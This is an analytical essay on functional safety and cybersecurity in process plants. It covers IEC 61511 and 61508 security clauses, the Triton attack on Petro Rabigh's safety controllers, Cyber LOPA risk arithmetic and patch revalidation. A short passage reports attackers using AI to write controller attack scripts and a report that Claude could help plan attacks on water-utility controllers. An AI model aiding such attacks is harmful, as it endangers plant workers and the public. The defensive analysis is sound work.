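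A model can also become essential without any change to its software if operators come to rely on its advice or the plant stops maintaining the older controller. Periodically disconnecting the model, while the process is steady and staff are ready, would show whether the plant can still run and shut down without it.

### What IEC 61511 requires of plants

IEC 61511 approaches the subject from the safety side. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition sets out what the security risk assessment of the SIS must contain, and *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces its text. The plant must describe:

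- the devices covered, including any connected to the SIS
- the threats, both deliberate attacks and human error
- the possible consequences and their likelihood
- the measures taken against the threats

The assessment must also consider each phase of the system's life and decide what further risk reduction is needed. A note allows it to cover anything from a single safety function to every safety instrumented system in a company, so a company-wide study could meet the clause while giving little attention to a particular reactor.

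Clause 11.2.12, on resilience against the identified risks, sets no minimum, so a plant that identifies few risks needs little resilience.

Clause 11.7.3, on the engineering interface, requires access protection for changes to the program, the voting between sensors, and bypasses. A bypass switches off part of the trip, for instance while a technician tests a thermometer. Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Clause 11.8.6 deals with forcing, in which an engineer holds a signal at a chosen value. Forcing the reactor's thermometers to 120 °C would stop the trip from responding to the real temperature, just as if they were all stuck. The standard therefore allows forcing on a working SIS only with procedures and access security, and it requires an announcement or an alarm.

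These clauses protect the SIS from intruders. Clause 8.2.4 does not require a description of the harm that security measures themselves might do, such as a firewall blocking a signal the trip needs. Plant staff have to catch such harm through the standard's general rules on modifying an SIS.

"IEC 61511:2026 SER", which IEC (2026) dates 13 February 2026, is a discounted pack of existing documents, not a new edition of the standard. Part 1 is still the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment. IEC (2024) sold a pack of the same five documents, so the security clauses have not changed.

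### The third edition of IEC 61508

The general safety standard, IEC 61508, is due for a substantial revision. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that national committees submitted more than 250 comments on the 2010 edition, some of which asked for better treatment of security. Ladkin, a system safety specialist, was then on both teams revising the standard.

Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, describes two rival proposals. Ladkin's own would have turned two recommendations on security analysis into requirements. It would also have required plants to set and fulfil security requirements that address the weaknesses found. The other proposal would have excluded security analysis from the standard.

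IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft circulated for voting in February 2025, requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, as the 2010 edition did. Beyond the hazard and risk analysis, the draft has no binding requirements on attacks and refers readers to IEC 62443. It calls protective measures "essential" if an assessment finds a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but does not specify any. It also clarifies which classes of AI software the standard covers. In IEC's final draft (2026), the limit on security requirements applies to the whole series, not just part 1.

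Voting on the final draft of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC had not published it by early December. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition in early 2027.

### Would the clauses stop known weaknesses?

Ladkin's wider criticism, in the chapter on the two standards, is that the clauses would eliminate none of the weaknesses found at nuclear plants. The chapter takes its list of weaknesses from a 2015 report by Chatham House, a London research institute, and leaves the detailed proof to the reader "as an exercise". The table works through four of these weaknesses.

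| Weakness | Nearest clause in IEC 61511 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords left on devices | 11.7.3, protected engineering access | Should catch one on the SIS interface, but not one on a nearby router |
| Staff charging phones from control room USB ports | 8.2.4, risk assessment | Helps only if the assessors think of it |
| Undocumented internet connections | 8.2.4, risk assessment | Helps only if the assessors find them |
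| Contractor's infected computer used for remote maintenance (1992) | 11.7.3, authentication before changes | Would probably let the contractor in, since the work was authorised |

The criticism largely holds, although the claim that the clauses would eliminate none of the weaknesses is slightly too strong because of the first row. The clauses mostly require plants to look for problems and leave the remedies to the plants. However, the examples can't show that IEC 61511 has failed in practice, because they come from the nuclear industry, which has its own standards, and Chatham House published them before the 2016 edition.

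The usual reply is that a safety standard should not teach security, because IEC 62443 already does. Ladkin agrees that the methods belong in other documents, but proposes that a safety standard require proof that someone has applied them. A safety assessor could then have refused to approve a trip whose security requirements nobody had fulfilled.

A contributor to the mailing list discussion *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* calls reliance on IEC 62443 alone "woefully inadequate", even for industrial control. The contributor points out that the US guide to OT security lists threat sources and vulnerabilities that analysts could use in hazard analysis, but knows of no IEC standard with such a list.

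### Who reconciles the two sets of requirements

When one standard covers security and another covers safety, nobody is responsible for comparing their requirements. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, gives the example of an airport. Keeping its vending machines available as much as possible requires opening the terminal day and night, but security requires opening it only when guards are on duty. Ladkin asks which standard requires engineers to compare safety and security requirements and resolve the contradictions.

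IEC PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), was one attempt to avoid conflicts between safety functions and security countermeasures throughout a system's life. Its part on risk assessment had a clause headed "Conflict resolution". It was a publicly available specification, a provisional document that needs less agreement than a full standard and can last at most four years. The IEC withdrew it in January 2025, when that period ended.

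The nuclear industry has a full standard, IEC 62859, for coordinating safety and cybersecurity in a plant's control systems. Published in 2016, it sets requirements for fitting security into designs made for safety, avoiding conflicts between the two, and finding measures that serve both. IEC 62443 gives plants a priority to apply when a conflict appears, whereas IEC 62859 makes looking for conflicts part of the work. Nuclear engineers already classify control functions by importance to safety, so they have less need to argue about which are essential.

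For other industries, IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), is the main guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it makes recommendations rather than requirements. Security specialists assess the threats and choose countermeasures, which together form a "security environment". Safety engineers then analyse hazards on the assumption that those countermeasures work.

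This division lets safety engineers calculate a PFD without guessing what attackers will do, and lets each group keep to work it understands. A safety specification from the OPC Foundation, which develops communication standards for industrial equipment, takes the same approach. The specification assumes that a suitable security environment exists, leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds the final system, and excludes security from its compliance tests.

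In another message in the discussion of the report, Ladkin objects to the assumption because no step checks whether the threat assessment is complete. Ladkin prefers a definition from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, that lists the threats covered, so that a safety engineer can see what the protection leaves out. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, compares the security environment to a "magic money tree" because defining one does not help anyone build it or prove that it exists.

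Ladkin also thinks the report leaves out the harm that countermeasures can do to safety. That may be too harsh, because the published report has a subclause on trade-off analysis. But an engineer who assumes from the start that the countermeasures work has little reason to check whether they could cause harm.

The assumption can also make a safety calculation badly wrong. A 1% chance that an intruder has disabled the reactor's trip would triple the trip's PFD, as the shared power supply did, and lower the trip to SIL 1 while the plant's safety documents still show SIL 2.

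## Triton and the independence of safety systems

In 2017 intruders broke into the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, an operating refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, and tried to reprogram them. The plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) ran on Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Security researchers named the malware Triton, or Trisis. The controllers shut the refinery down twice, and no one was injured. In *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the FBI called it the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life at a plant running in an unsafe condition.

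### The two shutdowns

The intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study based on public reports. Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, has said they were there from 2014. They used stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation, a computer for writing and loading controller programs. The workstation was part of the normal control system but was also connected to the safety controllers, according to Dark Reading's summary of the US charges, *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

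The physical key switch on each Triconex controller was one more barrier. Engineers turn it to "program" before loading new code and should turn it back afterwards. At Petro Rabigh, several switches were in program mode when no work on the controllers was planned. The podcast Darknet Diaries suggests laziness as a possible reason and mentions that the walk from the control room takes ten minutes. Making one change properly would then take 40 minutes of walking, with one round trip to turn the key before loading the code and another to turn it back.

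On 2 June the intruders installed an early version of Triton on one controller. The controller's internal checks detected a problem within minutes, and the refinery shut down. Staff attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week.

Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives conflicting accounts of who missed the attack. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response in August, said that Schneider had collected the controller's logs, checked its mechanics and wrongly blamed a hardware failure. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said that the customer, not suspecting an attack, removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that their memory cleared when they lost power. The laboratory found no fault and sent them back.

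On either account, the examination showed only whether the equipment worked. Removing and testing a suspect processor is sensible safety practice, because the plant needs its trip function back. If Schneider's version is right, removing the processor also erased whatever the intruders had loaded. This is a conflict in the strict sense, though a small one, because safety engineers wanted to restore the trip quickly and investigators would have needed them to leave the processor powered and untouched.

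The intruders kept their access for another two months and returned with a version written for that model of controller. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers shut down together. The redundant processors inside each controller check one another's programs, and this check had failed. The refinery was idle for ten days, and Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. At that summer's oil price of roughly $50 a barrel, this equals fewer than 2,000 barrels a day, so it can hardly cover all the refinery's lost sales. This time the company suspected an attack, and investigators found the malware.

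### What the attackers could have done

The targeted controllers handled burner management and sulphur recovery. Failures there can cause explosions or release hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. Gutmanis considered a gas release the worst case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety system while making it appear to run normally.

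The attackers could have created the danger without waiting for an accidental fault. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* explains that attackers who reprogram both the control system and the safety system could push a plant into a dangerous state without alerting staff or triggering a trip. Idaho National Laboratory had demonstrated this kind of deception at least ten years earlier. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers controlled a workstation with access to both systems, and the US Treasury, quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that they also tried to disrupt the normal control system.

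The attackers probably did not intend the shutdowns. The UK's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022) cites evidence that the August shutdown was inadvertent, and the FBI blames bugs in the malware. The safety controllers worked as designed, and a check meant for random faults also revealed tampering, so safety and security reinforced each other. But the check worked because the attackers had made mistakes, and a plant cannot count on such mistakes in its safety calculations. After August, the attackers went back into a file server to learn how the company had responded.

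### Who did it

US and British authorities blame Triton on the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow. The US Treasury's OFAC (2020) sanctioned the institute in October 2020 for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. In March 2022 the United States unsealed an indictment charging Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents* announced British sanctions on the institute the same day. The US Treasury then sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director and its deputy director.

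The indictment also alleges that the group studied similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to get into their owner's computers. An indictment is an allegation and a sanctions notice gives a government's conclusion, so neither is a court finding.

If the attribution is right, Petro Rabigh faced the kind of attacker that security level 4 in IEC 62443 is meant to protect against. But the attacker exploited ordinary weaknesses: a bad firewall setting, stolen passwords and key switches left in the wrong position.

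### The security controls that followed

Triton was an attack on safety, not a conflict between safety and security. But it persuaded governments and manufacturers that safety systems need more security controls, and each control can interfere with the trip it protects. The left column below lists measures from the FBI's advice, much of which Schneider and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had given earlier. The right column gives one way each measure could cause trouble at the reactor.

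| Advice | Possible trouble for safety |
|---|---|
| Control who turns the key and audit the keys | Someone must find the key before correcting a faulty trip program |
| Lock controllers in cabinets | A technician reaches a failing controller later |
| Scan every disk and USB stick before using it on the safety network | An urgent correction waits for the scan |
| Move to newer controller software, available from June 2018 | New software can bring new faults into a working trip |
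| Keep safety systems on isolated networks | Operators and security staff cannot see what the SIS is doing |
| Show operators an alarm when a key is in program mode | The SIS must send a signal out of its isolated network |

The first three cause delays of minutes, which a plant can plan for by, for example, keeping a spare key with the shift supervisor. The fourth raises the question of when, if ever, to patch a safety system. The last two conflict with each other, and that conflict goes back to the original reason for separating safety systems.

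### Independence and the link that breaks it

The reactor calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the protection layers fail independently. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, note that IEC 61511 strongly recommends complete separation between the BPCS and the SIS, including their sensors, valves and power supplies. Industry has largely followed this advice, so it is reasonable to treat random failures in the two systems as independent.

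The exception is the data link that many plants install so that operators can see the SIS's readings. It lets an intruder reach the SIS either directly over the control network or by first entering the BPCS and then crossing the link. The second route may be easier because the SIS treats the BPCS as trusted.

Tantawy and colleagues work out how much this matters with illustrative probabilities for a laboratory plant. They put the chance of a direct compromise at 0.033 for the BPCS and 0.003 for the SIS. An attacker who holds the BPCS gets across to the SIS with probability 0.0426, and one who holds the SIS gets across to the BPCS with probability 0.2813. On these figures, the overall chance of compromise is about 0.034 for the BPCS and 0.0044 for the SIS. If the two events were independent, the chance of losing both would be

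0.034 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.00015.

The formula that takes the link into account gives 0.0023, about 16 times as much.

### Separate, interfaced and integrated designs

*Managing Your Risk*, a 2017 Siemens white paper, compares four ways of arranging the two systems. It gives the drawbacks listed below for the first two designs but none for the integrated designs, so the last two entries in the drawbacks column are inferred from the designs themselves.

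| Design | Connection between BPCS and SIS | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | None | No network route into the SIS | Staff carry files across on USB sticks |
| Interfaced | A gateway passes some data, often between products of different makers | Operators see part of the SIS's state | The protocols suit safety data such as bypasses poorly |
| Integrated, two zones | Separate networks with a firewall between them, usually one maker | Shared tools, training and spare parts | One maker's flaw may affect both systems |
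| Integrated, one zone | One network, and optionally one controller | Lowest hardware cost | Separation depends on software |

Siemens, which sells integrated systems, makes a reasonable case for them. People who trust an air gap to protect them become careless, and old isolated systems often have little security of their own. Malware has reached the International Space Station several times. Integrated products can include access protection, certified communication for safety signals, and signatures that reveal changes to the program. Siemens therefore calls it "misguided" to treat air gaps and diverse equipment as the most effective defence.

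Gutmanis said that the Petro Rabigh plant had a secure architecture on paper, but a poorly configured buffer zone between the office and control networks let the attackers through. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Dragos found the safety instrumented system connected to the operations network, against best practice.

The other half of the argument is weaker. A network connection let the attackers collect log files, learn how the controllers communicated, and correct the malware after it failed in June so that they could try again in August. Someone who has to rely on an infected USB stick gets few attempts and may never find out why one failed. An air gap therefore still gives substantial protection even if malware occasionally crosses it. The attack on Petro Rabigh took place in the same year that the white paper reported very few,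 if any, recent examples of a security breach compromising a safety function.

Sharing one controller between control and safety could also let an attacker who found a flaw in it open the reactor's feed valve and suppress the trip with one intrusion instead of two. The firewall, signatures and program checks may well stop the attacker, but they would be the only thing keeping two protection layers from failing together.

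### Monitoring a system that should have no connections

Security staff need a network connection to the SIS to detect remotely when somebody changes the trip's program, but strict separation forbids one. Because nobody was looking for such changes at Petro Rabigh, the intruders were able to run their software repeatedly for two months, from June to August.

The FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data leave the safety instrumented system (SIS) but physically cannot carry anything back. The gateway could transmit the reactor's temperature readings and an alarm for the key switch. If only the key switch needed monitoring, a pair of wires carrying an on/off signal would be enough.

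Because the path is one-way, monitoring software outside the safety network cannot request a copy of a controller's program. A device inside the network must fetch the copy and send it out, and engineers then have to make sure that this device cannot disturb the trip. Operators can no longer set bypasses from their normal screens, an ability Siemens counts among the advantages of integration. The gateway also does not protect against a contractor's laptop plugged in behind it.

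Much of the evidence at Petro Rabigh lay outside the SIS. The company's antivirus software had flagged traffic from a password-stealing tool, and investigators found remote sessions running from the office network to the engineering workstations. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs before the August shutdown and judged that staff were likely to have noticed 14 of them in the 90 days leading up to it. It estimates that following these up could have cut the time to understand the attack to less than 10 days. Signs are easier to pick out in hindsight than among a refinery's daily alarms, but someone watching the firewall and the workstation could have seen most of them without any connection to the safety controllers.

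### What an attacker does to the PFD sum

Accidental overheating alone gives the reactor 0.0005 runaways a year. Suppose that an attacker who can both overheat the reactor and disable the trip succeeds once in 1,000 years. The trip does nothing to reduce that rate, so engineers have to add it to the product:

0.1 × 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.0015 runaways a year, or one in about 670 years.

The owner tolerates a rate of one in 1,000 years. The usual remedy, a more reliable trip, would not meet that limit. A SIL 3 trip with a PFD of 0.0005, a tenth of the original's, would lower the total only to 0.00105 a year, because no trip can bring the total below the rate of successful attacks. To stay within the limit with the original trip, the owner must keep successful attacks to at most one in 2,000 years.

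### Cyber LOPA

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is the industry's name for this kind of sum. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every existing layer fails, and add the results. They compare the total with the rate the owner tolerates, and the gap sets the reliability of the trip. Tantawy and colleagues extended the method to include attacks. Let T be the tolerated accident rate, a the chance that an attacker compromises the SIS directly, and b the chance that an attacker who holds the BPCS crosses over into the SIS. The limit on the trip's PFD from random failures is then

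PFD ≤ [T − γ₁a − γ₂b(1 − a)] / [γ₃(1 − a) − γ₂b(1 − a)].

The three constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ combine the frequency of the starting events, the reliability of the other layers and the chance that an attacker compromises the BPCS. The numerator is the tolerated rate minus the rate of accidents that attacks on the trip would cause. The denominator is roughly the accident rate without a trip. If every attack probability is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary LOPA.

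The case study concerns a chemical reactor that can overflow. The reactor is a simulation at Qatar University, run by real industrial control equipment. An overflow could kill two or more people, so the tolerated rate is one in a million years. The control system fails once in 10 years, the dike around the tank fails to contain the spill one time in 100, and operators fail to step in one time in 10:

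0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year.

The other starting events bring the total to 0.000113. That is 113 times the tolerated rate, so ordinary LOPA asks for a trip that reduces the risk 113 times. With attacks included, and in units of the tolerated rate, the formula becomes

PFD ≤ [1 − 148.68a − 7.6b(1 − a)] / [(117 − 7.6b)(1 − a)].

| Case | a | b | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
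| Ordinary LOPA | not counted | not counted | 113 |
| Perfectly secure SIS | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Chosen design target | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
| Design after a security assessment | 0.004 | 0.03 | 643 |

Even a perfectly secure SIS needs a risk reduction of slightly more than 113, because attackers can still make the control system fail. Tantawy and colleagues picked the design target of 500 from a chart of possible combinations and supposed that engineers then built a trip with a risk reduction of 600. The last row, also invented for illustration, shows the security assessment of that trip, which raises the requirement to 643. The trip falls short, so the engineers improve it to 650.

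At the design target, attacks account for 77% of the tolerated accident rate. That leaves 23% for random failures of the trip, so the required risk reduction rises more than fourfold, from 113 to 500. A plant that ignored attacks and installed a trip with a risk reduction of 113 would have about 1.8 accidents in a million years instead of one. The shortfall is hard to spot because both values fall in SIL 2, so a trip can have the required grade and still miss the target.

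As in the simpler sum for the reactor, attacks alone can use up the whole tolerated rate. This happens if a exceeds about 0.0067 or b exceeds about 0.13, and then no trip suffices, however reliable. Engineers would have to improve security or add another protection layer, because better sensors and valves could not help.

### Are the attack probabilities guesses?

Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that their attack probabilities are largely estimates. They call the probability of a successful attack "subject to debate" and note that nobody has published agreed data for it like the data on valve failures. Their figures come from a public vulnerability database and their experience of trying to break into the test equipment. Most inputs are round numbers such as 0.1 and 0.5, so a result like 0.2813 looks much more exact than it is.

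Walkington and Sugavanam, consultants at the equipment maker ABB, argue in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* (2019) that companies can quantify safety risk but must assess security risk qualitatively. They add that historical data on attacks are largely unavailable.

Tantawy and colleagues reply that their result is not too sensitive to errors. When attack probabilities are small, a change of 0.001 in a changes the required risk reduction by about 15%, which seldom matters because each SIL covers a factor of ten. Their own design target is outside that range. If a is 0.004 instead of 0.003, with b unchanged, the required risk reduction rises from 500 to about 1,400 and the trip moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3, yet no security assessment is precise enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

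The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate, and Tantawy and colleagues concede that critics may call it impossible. They assume that an attacker reaches the control network once every 100 years. At that rate, 74 of the 77 percentage points come from accidental events that occur while the trip is compromised, and only 3 from overflows that an attacker starts. The Petro Rabigh case suggests that a prominent refinery should expect attackers to reach its network more often. The first three columns below apply their formula to other frequencies and keep everything else at the design target. The last column adds a purely mechanical safeguard that works nine times in ten, such as an overflow pipe leading to a catch tank.

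| An attacker reaches the control network | Share of tolerated rate used up by attacks | Required risk reduction | The same, with an overflow pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 77% | 500 | 13 |
| Once in 20 years | 87% | 930 | 13 |
| Once in 10 years | over 99% | about 30,000 | 14 |
| Once a year | 327% | No trip is good enough | 36 |

Even these figures may understate the plant's risk, because the model assumes that operators still step in nine times out of ten during an attack. An attacker who controls the operators' screens could prevent them from stepping in.

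The third column justifies the objection, since a tenfold change in a guessed number raises the requirement from an ordinary trip to one of the most reliable that engineers specify. But leaving attacks out is also a guess, because it sets their probability to zero, and the attack on Petro Rabigh showed that this is wrong. The formula is more useful for finding which designs depend on the guess. With an overflow pipe, a SIL 1 trip is enough in all four rows, because the pipe has no program for an attacker to change and works the same whether the overflow is accidental or deliberate.

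## Patching and the duty to revalidate

After Triton, the FBI advised owners of Triconex controllers to move to newer software. Every plant with a programmable safety system has to decide whether and when to do the same whenever its supplier issues a patch, a software change that removes a flaw. The argument that patching conflicts with safety has three premises:

1. Attackers exploit known flaws, so a plant should patch quickly.
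2. Any change to a safety system can introduce faults, so engineers should analyse and retest the system before relying on it.
3. Many plants stop only at planned intervals, so the retest has to wait.

If all three hold, the plant must run for months with either a known flaw or untested software. How well they hold depends on the plant and the flaw.

### How quickly attackers use known flaws

In August 2026 five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned that attackers were preparing to disrupt American plants by targeting programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run control loops. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that the attackers search the internet for exposed controllers, use AI to write attack scripts from public information, and disguise the scripts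 as monitoring tools. Their targets include Siemens's F-series safety controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance, and they did not name a culprit or report any physical damage.

The agencies believe that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write such tools. Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests industrial systems for weaknesses, said in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Two weeks later, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covered a report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers used by water utilities. *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) summed up the situation as "not disastrous just yet".

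This evidence supports patching exposed controllers quickly, but it is less relevant to a trip on an isolated network. Part of the Siemens campaign also needs no software flaw, because attackers can reach some controllers from the internet using default passwords or with almost no authentication. A patch would leave those controllers open, while disconnecting them from the internet would block the attackers' scans. The agencies advise owners to patch internet-facing controllers first, along with those in the buffer zone between the office and the plant.

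### When the patch is slow to arrive

A plant cannot install a patch that its supplier has not released, and industrial suppliers often depend on software written by others. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP matters to plants because many industrial devices contain a small web server that lets engineers check settings in a browser.

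Within days, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and others had confirmed that the flaws affected some of their products. On 2 November CERT@VDE, a German centre that coordinates industrial security advisories, published an advisory for WAGO's controllers and another for teaching software from Festo. According to CERT@VDE's *Two critical PHP vulnerabilities in several Festo Didactic products* (2026), the Festo products bundled a web server containing the vulnerable PHP.

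Other suppliers took longer. Industrial Cyber Brief's *ABB MNS gateways hit by PHP and NTFS-3G flaws, no fix yet* (2026), an item in an AI-powered news digest, appeared on 1 December, about six weeks after PHP released its fix. It mentions earlier advisories for devices from Pilz, which makes safety equipment, and DURAG, which makes flame monitors. ABB had no reports of attacks on its products. The next day, the digest's *Phoenix Contact routers and network devices have PHP flaws* (2026) covered routers that vendors and engineers often use to connect to plant systems remotely.

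Attackers used the PHP flaws, but less than many people had feared. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported in late October that CISA had confirmed exploitation but researchers saw no sign of mass attacks. A plant that waited for a tested patch therefore probably came to no harm, although nobody could have known that in advance.

The delay is longer when the flaw is in software inside the controller. Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026) describes about 40 vulnerabilities in CODESYS, a software package that, by its vendor's count, runs on over 10 million controllers from more than 500 manufacturers. The worst lets an attacker take over a controller without a password. Owners of ordinary industrial PCs that run CODESYS can install its updates directly, although the Linux version was still due in December 2026. Owners of dedicated controllers have to wait for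 the manufacturer to build the fix into the device's firmware.

### When the update does the damage

In March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and the update synchronised data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The plant's safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down one of the two reactors for 48 hours. Brian Krebs reported in the *Washington Post* that the engineers knew the two systems communicated in both directions but did not know that the update would force a reset.

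The safety systems at Hatch failed in the safe direction, with a spurious trip. A similar reset could instead leave a safety system holding an old, normal reading, which would hide a real danger. Hatch also shows why analyzing only the safety system is not enough. Nobody changed the safety system or any computer in the control network, so a rule requiring staff to retest the safety system after modifying it would not have applied.

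In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for signs of intrusion, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Industrial Defender's *The Importance of Testing & Validating Software Updates in OT* (2024) describes grounded flights and closed banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Administrators had to attach a keyboard to each one and start it in safe mode. *Business Insider* reported that Tesla stopped some production lines in Texas and Nevada.

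Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program, so that others would find its faults first. That setting did not protect them, because it did not apply to the separate files that define what the program looks for. A plant's patch procedure can fail in the same way if it controls software versions but lets a security tool download detection rules automatically.

At the chemical reactor, such a crash would probably leave the trip working, since the trip has its own logic. But it could blank the operator's screen and hide the 135 °C alarm, in which case the security product would have removed one of the plant's protection layers.

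These cases establish that updates can cause harm, but not how often they do. Nobody reports the thousands of updates that go well.

### From a supplier's patch to a running trip

Under IEC TR 62443-2-3, the part of the IEC 62443 series on patching, suppliers test patches for the products they sell, including patches to the underlying operating system, and tell owners which ones they approve. The owner then decides whether and when to install them. IEC 61511 requires any modification of the SIS to be authorised, and its effect on safety analysed, before work begins.

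For the reactor's trip, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. **Applicability.** Engineers check whether the trip's controller has the flaw and whether an attacker could reach it. This requires an accurate list of controllers and firmware versions. Many plants lack one, and it is the first thing the US agencies ask Siemens owners to compile.
2. **Impact analysis.** They work out what the patch changes and which parts of the trip depend on it. They also have to look at connected equipment, as Hatch shows.
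3. **Offline test.** They install the patch on a spare controller with the same program and feed it simulated temperatures. Stouffer and colleagues recommend testing on a comparable offline system because a patch that removes a vulnerability can create a larger risk to production or safety.
4. **Shutdown window.** They schedule the installation for a time when the reactor is stopped and cold, and save a copy of the working program and settings.
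5. **Revalidation.** With the patch installed, they raise two of the three thermometer signals above 150 °C and confirm that the feed valve closes and the vent opens. They repeat this for each pair and check that one high reading alone does not trip the reactor. They also time the response, which must stay near 12 seconds.
6. **Rollback.** If anything fails, they restore the old version and repeat the checks on it.

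*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* sets out the principle that engineers should revalidate new code to the degree of assurance that the system's criticality requires. IEC 61508 strongly recommends an impact analysis at every SIL, but strongly recommends revalidating the complete system only at SIL 3 and 4. Engineers therefore have some room for judgement when retesting the reactor's SIL 2 trip.

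An impact analysis can show that a small patch requires much larger changes. *OT Patch Management*, a guide from the vendor Verve Industrial, describes an update to a manufacturer's engineering software that prevents staff from working on the controllers until they also update the firmware of the controllers and their input and output cards. That may require an unplanned outage. At the reactor, staff who installed the engineering update in March might be unable to correct a fault in the trip's program until the annual shutdown.

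Some devices refuse to install older firmware, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw, but this also stops engineers from rolling back a bad patch. A reasonable compromise is to allow older versions only when someone turns a physical key on the controller, provided that staff turn it back afterwards, which they failed to do at Petro Rabigh.

In their advice on the Siemens controllers, the agencies ask owners to apply critical patches "as soon as possible" and to test every update in a development environment before using it in production. These requests conflict unless the owner already has a spare controller and a prepared test. Otherwise, the owner must spend weeks buying equipment and building a test before applying the patch.

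### Waiting for a shutdown

Reactor staff test the trip once a year, so a patch released at a random time waits six months on average for the next planned shutdown. Some refineries and petrochemical units run for several years between major shutdowns. With four years between shutdowns, the average wait is two years.

Plants can partly choose how long a patch waits. Staff who have already tested a patch offline can install it during an unplanned stop, such as Petro Rabigh's week-long shutdown in June 2017. Some safety controllers have redundant processors that engineers can update one at a time while the process runs. This avoids a shutdown but reduces redundancy during the work, and afterwards every processor has the same new code with the same possible fault. Engineers also cannot fully test a trip without activating it or at least bypassing the valves.

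Suppose a flaw in the controller of a reactor's overheating trip becomes public six months before the annual shutdown. Installing the patch immediately without testing it has a 1% chance of silently disabling the trip. If staff wait until the shutdown, attackers have a 1% chance per year of using the flaw to disable the trip. The annual test would reveal a disabled trip in either case. The reactor overheats by chance about once every 10 years.

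- Patching untested: 0.01 × 0.5 years × 0.1 demands a year = 0.0005.
- Waiting, if the attacker can only disable the trip: there is a 0.5% chance of an attack, which leaves the trip disabled for three months on average, so 0.005 × 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001.
- Waiting, if the attacker can also overheat the reactor: 0.005.

These are the chances of a runaway over the six months, on top of the 0.00025 from ordinary hidden faults. The table also includes two other options. In one, staff stop the reactor at once, install the patch and run a test that finds 90% of faults. In the other, they wait but block 95% of attacks by other means.

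| Choice | Attacker can only disable the trip | Attacker can also overheat the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at once, untested | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Wait six months | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Wait, with 19 in 20 attacks blocked | 0.000006 | 0.00025 |
| Stop, patch and test | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The inputs are invented, and Cyber LOPA was very sensitive to guesses like the 1% attack rate. But the comparison between the columns does not depend much on the exact figures. If an intruder can reach only the trip, waiting is safer than installing an untested patch, but if the intruder can also reach normal control, as at Petro Rabigh, waiting is ten times more dangerous. A plant that keeps its safety and control systems well separated therefore has more time to test patches.

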